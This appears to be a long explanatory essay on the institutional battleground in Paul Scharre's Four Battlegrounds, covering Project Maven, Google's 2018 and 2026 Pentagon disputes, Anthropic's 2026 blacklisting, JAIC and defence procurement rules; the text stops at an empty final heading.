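# Institutions in Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds: how the US and Chinese militaries adopt AI

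## Why Scharre counts institutions among the sources of AI power

*Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (W. W. Norton, February 2023), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, is about how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the balance of power between states, above all the United States and China. According to *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile from his old university, WashU, Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and did several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he led the working group that drafted the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. TIME reports that he left in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he is now executive vice president. The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, has also been called the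 Department of War since September 2025.

Scharre wanted to know which resources a government should count to measure its strength in an age of AI, as it might once have counted coal and steel. He chose four: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. Data are the examples from which machine-learning systems (programs that find patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules) learn, and he thinks their fit to the task matters more than the number of citizens a state can collect them from. Computing hardware means the advanced chips that train and run those systems, and the United States and its allies control the tools that chipmakers need. Talent means researchers and engineers. China produces more of the best ones than any other country but loses many to American universities and firms.

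Scharre's fourth source of AI power is institutions. Soon after the book came out, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he defined them as the organisations that affect how countries adopt and employ AI. He told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that they are the organisations that turn data, chips and people into useful applications. Together, these definitions cover any organisation whose rules, budgets and habits determine how well a country adopts and uses AI. Adoption here means getting a technology into regular use by the people it is meant for, so an army can invent, buy or demonstrate a system without adopting it.

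In its summary of the book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the think tank CNAS calls institutions "maybe the most critical" of the four battlegrounds. Anthony King (2023) takes the word more narrowly than Scharre means it. When he quotes the book's list of battlegrounds in *AI At War*, he inserts "tech companies" after "institutions" as an explanation. That leaves out procurement offices and the armed services, which is odd, because King goes on to discuss Pentagon contracting at some length.

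### Similar technology, unequal use

Scharre's argument begins with who pays for AI. He told the Carnegie Council that in 1960 the Defense Department alone controlled 36 per cent of the world's spending on research and development. Its share is now about 3 per cent. With the larger share, the department could decide that rockets mattered and get the world's engineers to work on them. Secret defence laboratories invented stealth technology under that kind of system, and the United States kept a long lead in it. Private companies develop AI, so the Pentagon has to bring it in from them, using purchasing procedures that officials built for technology that flowed out of the military.

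Rivals can import AI technology too. In the Council on Foreign Relations episode, Scharre said China was "only a few months behind" some of the most advanced American breakthroughs. He leaves algorithms off his list of battlegrounds because they are hard to keep secret. If two militaries can draw on roughly the same technology, the advantage goes to the one that finds the jobs AI does well, tests the systems enough to trust them, buys them before they are out of date and reorganises its units around them. Organisations do this work, and a country with plenty of chips and engineers can still do it badly.

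Scharre himself somewhat weakened the premise of similar access when he said, in the same conversation, that without advanced chips China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". The two claims are compatible if most military uses can rely on systems well short of the most advanced. Still, the better American export controls work, the less difference institutions make. His assessment of the contest helps explain why he cares about them anyway. When Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours on 23 and 24 October 2025, he gave the United States huge advantages in hardware and talent and called data roughly even. He said institutions were probably a level playing field, which makes them a large part of what he sees as still undecided.

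### The carrier example

Scharre keeps returning to the historical example of the aeroplane. Americans invented it, but he told the Council on Foreign Relations that by the Second World War this gave the United States no meaningful advantage. All the great powers had aircraft and were experimenting with ways to use them. The United States and Japan changed naval warfare by working out how to fight from aircraft carriers. Britain had access to the same technology but fell behind because of what Scharre calls "bureaucratic and cultural squabbles".

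In a 2025 conversation with the forecasting group Sentinel, *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre went further and said that Britain had been ahead in inventing carrier aviation but lost its lead. This second version is closer to the record. The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. That same year, the government merged the army's and navy's air arms into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until May 1939. For those two decades, the RAF was responsible for the navy's carrier aircraft, although its leaders thought mainly about bombers.

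Britain's case shows that a country can invent something, build it early and still lose its lead because of how it divides responsibility. Invention alone therefore doesn't settle the matter, but this one case can't establish how much institutions count. Scharre chose it knowing the outcome, and Britain differed from the other two navies in more than its bureaucracy. It had to plan for war in European waters, within range of land-based bombers, while the distances of the Pacific gave the Americans and Japanese a stronger reason to take their aircraft to sea. Separating these causes would require comparing several innovations across several countries, including some with the money but the wrong organisation and others with the right organisation but too little money.

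Scharre partly explains the British case by noting that peacetime militaries get very little feedback on what works. A navy in 1930 could not know whether carriers or battleships would win the next war, so navies settled such arguments by rank and habit. He told Sentinel that forces now fighting, as in Ukraine and Gaza, have the incentive to overcome these barriers and the information to judge what works.

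### Horowitz and Ding

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had made the wider comparison more than a decade earlier. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he examines what it took to adopt carrier warfare, nuclear weapons, pre-1914 battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Under his adoption-capacity theory, as summarised in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, an adopter needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. States that lack the money look for substitutes such as alliances, and fewer states manage to adopt an innovation at all when it requires deep reorganisation.

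*The Diffusion of Military Power*, in the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, retells another of his examples. The Soviet Union had the money and the naval experts during the Cold War but never built a carrier to match the American ones, partly for organisational reasons. Britain and the Soviet Union had very different political systems, yet both fell short with carriers despite having the money.

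Horowitz's version is more exact than Scharre's because it separates what an innovation costs from how much it disrupts the military adopting it. AI software is cheap to copy, so many states can afford to use it, and disruption becomes the main hurdle. Horowitz's version therefore implies that the Pentagon will find adoption especially hard, because a large, successful military has the most routines to give up.

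Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that the winners of the industrial revolutions were the countries that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries over decades. Inventing it first or dominating one new sector mattered less. A wide supply of ordinary engineers made the spread possible. Scharre also calls AI a general-purpose technology and compares it with industrialisation, but the institutions he considers decisive are mostly inside or next to the Defense Department, while Ding's are technical colleges and training systems. Ding is also less worried about China, whose research he thinks has run well ahead of its ability to spread new technology through the economy.

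### What the critics dispute

In *Book review*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong doubts that adoption is the main contest. The reviewer sees few signs that China can match American research on the most general and capable systems, and has the intuition that such research matters more than deploying the AI of 2022. The reviewer finds nothing clearly wrong with the worry that China's military might adopt AI faster, but expects chip restrictions to matter more within three to five years, and basic research to matter more after that.

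Scharre gave his best answer in his 80,000 Hours interview. He estimated that the gap between leading American and Chinese laboratories was six to twelve months. He put the US military "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adoption, and maybe more like ten. Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead and the US military takes five years to adopt a new system. A Chinese military that took four years to adopt its own country's systems would be level with the US military, and if it took three, it would be a year ahead despite China's weaker laboratories.

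The calculation is correct, but its inputs are one expert's estimates, and it counts every year of progress equally. If a single year brings a system that makes its predecessors useless for some task, such as breaking into computer networks, the side that has it may not care how slowly the rest of its forces modernise. Scharre also grants that laboratories could stop publishing, in which case algorithms might become an advantage. But faster research makes prompt adoption more important, since each year of delay then leaves a unit further behind.

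The economist Daniel Gross makes a different criticism in *Comment on Scharre*, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference volume. He likens the four battlegrounds to the "resource-based view" of business strategy, in which a firm's advantage lies in the resources it controls. He tentatively suggests that control may not be enough, because the resources also have to work together. He points to the US Army's Future Combat Systems program, which tried to build a linked family of weapons and failed because of its complexity.

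Scharre can reply that he already describes institutions as combining data, chips and talent. That is fair, but then institutions do not belong on the same list as those three, because they act more like a multiplier. A country whose institutions barely function gets next to nothing from the other three, however much of them it has.

Gross thinks change on this scale may wait for a crisis. He notes that Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War and the United States led at the end, drawing on science, research talent and industrial capacity it already had. If organisations can change in an emergency but chip factories can't be built in one, a government should worry about the factories first. Scharre could reply with the carrier example, since the Royal Navy regained control of its aircraft only in May 1939, which left it little time to benefit before the war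 began that September.

In *The More Dismal Science*, written for the same conference, Jon Lindsay (2024) calls the idea that better AI inputs yield more military power "plausible but incomplete". The outcome of a war also depends on how much each side will suffer to get its way, and he cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a technically superior American military failed to win decisively. His argument is compatible with the claim that institutions govern adoption, but it limits what a military can achieve by adopting AI.

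Divya Siddarth (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, thinks Scharre treats the subject too narrowly. She agrees that institutions are the most important battleground and praises his account of how start-ups get stuck at the Pentagon. But she wants an agenda "beyond building a pipeline between companies and the military" that also addresses the concentration of AI in a few firms, job losses and the public's lack of any say. Her criticism applies more to the book's proposals than to its definition of institutions, which is broad enough to include all of this. Scharre's cases are largely about defence, from procurement to Google's withdrawal from the Pentagon's Project Maven. By October 2025 he was saying more about her concerns. He told 80,000 Hours that what will matter is how societies adopt AI to raise productivity and welfare, and that the United States had handled the job losses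 of globalisation poorly.

### An adoption competition

In that interview he also said that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", not an arms race. Scholars use "arms race" for above-normal defence spending that two rivals provoke in each other, and Bloomberg found that AI made up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. "That's not even a priority," Scharre said. He had told the Carnegie Council that the figure was low mostly because of inertia. Each defence budget looks much like the last, he said, because ships and aircraft take decades, and officers are still unsure what the game-changing use of AI would be. Bloomberg's count was a couple of years old when he cited it in 2025, so it is poor evidence of current spending.

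On 4 March 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, Scharre argued in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that it is a fallacy to blame slow adoption on policies or "hand-wringing about ethics". The real obstacles, he writes, are "sclerotic bureaucracies, slow-moving acquisition processes, and military cultures that resist uncomfortable change". Frank Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, had found much the same message in Scharre's book, where the biggest hurdle is the government's own acquisition bureaucracy. Neither man measures the obstacles against each other, so the ranking rests on Scharre's experience and interviews.

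Scharre does give a reason to think that rules can help adoption. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, in part because its operators did not understand what the automation was doing. After the second incident, he writes, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

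## Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

The Pentagon launched Project Maven with a memo in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, and had an AI tool on the battlefield in under a year. Scharre's book uses the project as an example of how the military can work with commercial technology firms. The project also led to the best-known refusal by such a firm, when Google pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested.

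### From drone video to a working tool

By 2017 American drones and aircraft were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who ran Maven, told a Stanford class that analysts stared at screens for twelve-hour shifts and still couldn't get through the material, according to a write-up by the class's teacher, Steve Blank. The footage was valuable when someone had time to study it. King gives the example of Gorgon Stare, a round-the-clock aerial surveillance system. After a car bomb in Kabul, the Air Force worked back through the recording to the safe houses the attackers had used, but people had to do this by eye, which was very slow.

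Shanahan's team first looked for help inside the Defense Department. The military's laboratories were doing excellent AI research, he said, but had nothing that analysts could use soon. He blamed the "valley of death", the Pentagon's name for the gap between a successful prototype and a funded programme. Advisers at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office and at In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture fund, pointed him to YouTube, which processed enormous amounts of video every day.

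On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that set up Project Maven, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. The team started with about $70 million and had unusual backing for its size, because Work was the department's second most senior official. Shanahan saw his own job as protecting a "disrupter", someone who would not take no for an answer and would upset other offices.

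The team wanted software that could find people, vehicles and other objects in video and mark them for an analyst. To train a machine-learning system to do this, people draw a labelled box around each truck in thousands of images, and the program adjusts itself until its own boxes match theirs. By December 2017 the team had 150,000 hand-labelled images and expected to have a million by January 2018. Commercial engineers without security clearances could not use secret footage, so Work declassified some for training.

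Companies then had 90 days to show that their product was useful. Maven extended the contracts of those that made progress and dropped the rest. According to King, an ordinary Pentagon purchase took seven to ten years. The short trials suited software because nobody could say in advance how well a program would recognise trucks from a drone. Trying it was the quickest way to find out, and a failure took up only three months. The team also bought the software under a flexible contract that treated it permanently as research, so engineers could keep changing it after troops had started to use it.

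By July 2017 Maven had a first version that could detect 38 classes of object. By the end of the year special operations forces were using it on video from a small drone called ScanEagle in the fight against the Islamic State (ISIS). Scharre calls the tool "relatively simple".

Shanahan acknowledged that the early models did badly in the field. When troops first used the software in Afghanistan, it could not identify women in full-length burkas, because the training images contained none. The team retrained the model on the new footage. The first updates took four to five months, and later ones sometimes came roughly every two weeks. The team told users how a version had scored in testing, for example 95 per cent, and let them decide whether that was good enough.

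Maven's first users were at war, so they could give the feedback that Scharre finds missing in peacetime. Shanahan said special operators had never been shy about being "ruthlessly candid". An office that plans for a war with China can't test its tools in daily combat, so Maven's method may not transfer to it easily. Use by some special operations teams also falls short of adoption across the department. Shanahan called small units like Maven "critical" but "insufficient", and in 2018 he set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread what Maven had learned.

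### The protest at Google

Google joined Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor, supplying machine-learning software to recognise objects in unclassified drone video. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails that later leaked showed that sales staff expected at least $15 million at first, and perhaps $250 million a year as Maven grew. Many employees learned of the work only when the news site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018.

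In April more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly one in twenty of the workforce. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

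Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. Under them, Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Whether these principles would have ruled out Maven is debatable, because the weapons clause covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, and software that labels trucks has many purposes.

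Google's managers had told staff that the software was for "non-offensive uses" and only flagged images for a person to review. The employees' best answer was that finding an object is the first step in deciding whether to strike it, and that a supplier has no say over the later steps once it has delivered the software. They were right about where the technology was going, since by 2024 the Pentagon said Maven had helped target airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The employees also complained about consent, because many had joined a company that made search engines and email and had no warning that their work might be used in a drone programme.

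Work replied that the same analysis of video might save hundreds of American soldiers or innocent civilians from attack. Drones would fly and analysts would watch the video whether or not Google took part, and a tired analyst could also mistake a family for fighters. On this view, Google's departure only passed the job to companies whose staff would ask fewer questions. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American officer, added in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, so its scruples looked selective.

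The argument that someone else will do the job is a good reason to doubt that a protest will stop a weapon, but a much weaker reason for a person to take part when they don't want to. Shanahan drew a practical lesson about transparency, and recalled that twentieth-century companies had separate federal divisions that worked only on government projects. Engineers who join such a division know what they are joining, but a company whose best AI researchers all work on its main products may have little AI talent to put in one.

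### How much access the Pentagon lost

According to Scharre, military leaders feared that the protest would spread and cut them off from commercial AI, which they could no longer replace with their own research. But Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over Google's part of the work, Amazon and Microsoft also contributed, and Maven continued.

Google itself later returned to military work. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed from its principles the pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil,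 its chatbot platform for military staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

Google then signed a contract for classified work in April 2026, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays in Chinese the BBC's account of the terms, under which the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The models are not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, that phrase would permit both uses if a person is supervising.

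Google's staff objected again, with much less effect. In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to accept similar terms, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold out together, but neither company did. The employees thought the government was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in. Their call for joint action was sensible, because a single company's refusal in 2018 had done little to hinder the Pentagon.

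In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting the deal from inside while senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon contracts in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She had stopped work the day after Google announced the classified contract, using up her sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human". Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles.

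Google gave in to 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations in 2018 but not to protests in 2026, partly because it had more to lose. A place on the military's classified networks is harder to give up than a $9 million contract. Google's attitude to dissent had also hardened. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google now fear for their careers if they speak up. Google says it forbids retaliation and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

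All this supports Scharre's reading that the protest did not cut the Pentagon off, and events since his book came out have strengthened the case. It is still unclear whether Maven lost quality or time when Google left, because nobody has published a comparison of Google's models with their replacements.

### Anthropic's refusal

In Anthropic's case, the company's leadership refused the Defense Department's terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26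 February.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) noted that the government usually keeps this label for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. "America's warfighters will never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

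The government argues that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared. Beyond that, he argued that some trust in the armed forces is unavoidable, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He also worried about depending on the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memo in which Michael described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He took this as a sign that the company might one day disable its software.

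On the day of the refusal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to weapons that choose targets alone mainly because current models are not reliable enough. He offered to help improve them, and said the two limits had not, as far as he knew, held up the military's use of Claude. He also pointed out that the Pentagon had threatened both to exclude Claude as a security risk and to compel Anthropic to supply it as essential to national security.

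The disagreement over surveillance seems to have been real. A source told Axios that Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' data bought from brokers, including location and financial data. If that is right, "lawful" use included exactly what Amodei was worried about. Amodei also wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation, but press reports that Anthropic itself submitted to the court weaken that claim. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

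Anthropic's limits were also far narrower than those the Google employees had wanted. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, the Palantir targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, used Claude to suggest and rank targets in the 2026 war with Iran. In June an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab that, according to Amnesty International, killed 156 people. He said he did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

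Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Her ruling allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company for saying no (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

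On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without bad motives. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the lack of a remote "kill switch" was not decisive. The judges took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

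On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

### Replacing a supplier in wartime

The Pentagon found a substitute even faster than in 2018. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had a deal for the classified networks. OpenAI then had to amend the terms, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Scientific American, the changes followed criticism from inside and outside OpenAI and added surveillance limits of the kind Anthropic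 had asked for. The Pentagon could therefore accept some limits in writing, which makes it harder to believe that it blacklisted Anthropic over the wording alone.

Removing Claude took longer than signing a replacement. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 2 September, to remove it. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. By early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was quick for an organisation that Scharre put at least five years behind the frontier, but changing the model inside a platform that troops already use is much easier than getting them to start using a platform.

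Michael conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that users of the Maven platform liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better", though Michael ran the change and could be expected to say so.

So far, Scharre's conclusion holds for both refusals, since no single company has been able to deny the military commercial AI. The conclusion depends on the military having several good suppliers and at least one of them agreeing to the work. Many firms could build software to recognise trucks in 2018, but only a handful can build a leading language model, so a joint refusal of the kind the open letter proposed would have been a far more serious problem. Another risk, raised by Henderson's warning, is that companies will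 avoid defence work if a failed negotiation can get them blacklisted. The eight agreements in May suggest that this hasn't happened among the largest firms, but they are little evidence about smaller firms with less to gain.

The military may get little out of what it buys, even when suppliers are willing. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not build agents or connect to an email inbox. No AI company had refused the Pentagon either capability.

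## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's buying rules

Much of Scharre's complaint about American institutions is that the Pentagon buys software under rules developed for tanks, ships and aircraft. A tank takes years to design, changes little once built and stays in service for decades, so officials can describe what they want, budget for it and check the finished machine against the description. Software changes every few weeks, and nobody knows exactly what it should do until people have used it.

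### Rules made for tanks

A military service that wants a new system first writes down what the system must do. Until 2025, a joint board of senior officers also had to approve the requirements for larger programmes. It makes sense to fix armour, range and weight in advance, but for an AI tool the service has to guess what the technology will be able to do years later, and the contractor is then paid for meeting that guess.

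Planners begin work on each defence budget about two years before the spending starts. If an officer finds a useful program just after a service has closed its plans in the summer of 2026, the next chance to fund it is the budget for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. Congress is also often late to pass the budget, and then it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds spending at last year's level and generally forbids new programmes.

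Congress also divides the money by purpose. Research funds last two years, purchase funds usually three and upkeep funds one, and an office can't freely move money between them. These divisions suit a tank, which goes from design to production to repair, better than software, where engineers may fix a fault, add a feature and renew a licence in the same week. A security official also has to authorise each program for each network it runs on, and the official responsible for one network may refuse to accept tests done for another.

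These rules explain how a project falls into the valley of death. A small team pays for a trial with research money, and the trial goes well. But the unit that wants to keep the tool has no purchase money for it, because two years earlier nobody could have known to ask. The start-up still has to pay its engineers and may give up on the military before the money comes.

The rules help Congress control a very large department through yearly votes and restricted funds, and they make it harder for officials to steer contracts to friends by requiring open competition. Faster buying usually means giving officials more discretion.

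Scharre describes an AI start-up that had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires. It later sold itself to General Dynamics, one of the largest defence contractors, with more than 100,000 employees. A company that size can easily absorb the cost of paperwork, but in a company of ten people a compliance officer takes the place of an engineer. After the sale, the Pentagon still had access to the technology but had one fewer independent supplier.

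His other example is JEDI, a plan to build a single cloud-computing system for the whole department, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon proposed it in 2017 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to the company had tainted the decision, and a judge stopped the work in early 2020. In July 2021, after four years without a usable system, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying it no longer met the department's needs. Its replacement, the cloud contract that Google shares with three other companies, came only in December 2022. JEDI is an imperfect example of slow rules, because the Pentagon had insisted on a single winner for a huge contract, which gave every loser a strong reason to sue.

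The main workaround is the Defense Innovation Unit, which the Pentagon opened in Silicon Valley in 2015. It publishes a problem, such as spotting faults in aircraft engines, and asks companies for a short pitch. It then aims to sign a prototype contract within 60 to 90 days, under a legal authority that exempts such deals from most procurement regulations. If the prototype works, the military can buy it in quantity without a new competition.

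That removes a lot of paperwork, but a service still needs money in its own budget to buy the finished product. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2025 that about half of the unit's completed prototypes had led to production. It also found that the unit lacked the measures to tell whether it was achieving its larger aims. Half is a respectable rate for experiments, but it is a limited guide to how widely troops used the products.

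### What the JAIC could and could not do

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was meant to address the problem centrally. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, created it with a memo on 27 June 2018, and Jack Shanahan (no relation) became its first director. Maven had served intelligence analysts, and the JAIC was to bring AI to the rest of the department by running projects that several services could share and by supplying the data, tools and standards that each would otherwise have to create itself.

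The JAIC's first projects were deliberately modest. One predicted when parts of Black Hawk helicopters would fail, so that mechanics could replace them in time. Another used software to find the edge of a wildfire in aerial video and map it for firefighters, whose existing maps could be many hours old. The JAIC also worked on assessing flood damage from images. Few engineers would object to such work, which probably mattered in the months after the protest at Google. In 2020 the JAIC moved closer to combat, with a contract worth up to $800 million for the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to support AI for joint warfighting.

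The JAIC had about $90 million in its first full year, and the Pentagon asked for $208 million for fiscal 2020. The services were supposed to coordinate with it on any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. But the JAIC could not veto those projects or move a service's money or staff to a better one. At first it also depended on other offices to sign its contracts.

In a 2019 study required by Congress, Danielle Tarraf and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded that the Pentagon had given the JAIC an ambitious task without the visibility, authority or resources to carry it out. Congress responded in its defence law for 2021 by having the JAIC's director report to the department's top leadership and letting the JAIC itself award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. By then the JAIC was moving from building its own products to helping other offices build theirs,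 partly through a shared cloud platform for developers.

The GAO found in 2022 that the department still had no complete list of its AI work. The JAIC had helped count 685 projects, but the list left out classified projects and those paid for with operation and maintenance funds. The JAIC was meant to coordinate military AI but could not track all of it, partly because of how Congress divides the money.

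In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the next administration's deputy secretary, ordered the JAIC to merge with the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers. They formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over fully in June 2022. The merger made sense because AI projects tend to stall on messy data, and the JAIC did not control the data. But it also ended the JAIC a little over a year after Congress had strengthened it, too soon to learn whether the new powers were enough.

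In August 2025 the Pentagon put the CDAO under its research chief, so the office no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, following an order from President Trump to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government.

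### How the Maven Smart System grew

Maven's later history shows how a project can survive these rules. In 2022 the Pentagon split the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over the software that recognises objects. The CDAO handled text-based functions and paid for licences for the Maven Smart System, as the think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

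Congress held up part of the split that autumn by starting fiscal 2023 under a stopgap funding measure. Margaret Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy chief, called this "really the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, describes the delay as affecting the portions bound for the CDAO, although it is sometimes associated with the NGA's share.

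The Smart System developed largely outside headquarters. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers used the software on realistic targeting problems alongside engineers from the companies building it, who could change it before the next round. The corps thus gave Maven some of the feedback that special operators had provided in wartime.

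The system puts information from many sources on a single map. Software marks a possible target in drone or satellite video, and a person checks it. The user can then compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can also send the order and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand. By 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into the system.

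In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a limited number of operators had been using a prototype, and that the contract was meant to extend it to thousands of people at five commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling is only the most the department may spend, but officials said they raised it because they expected more demand.

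The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had passed 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol linked the latest increase to the war with Iran. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that staff now use the system for logistics, readiness and budget data as well as targeting.

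### When Maven became a program of record

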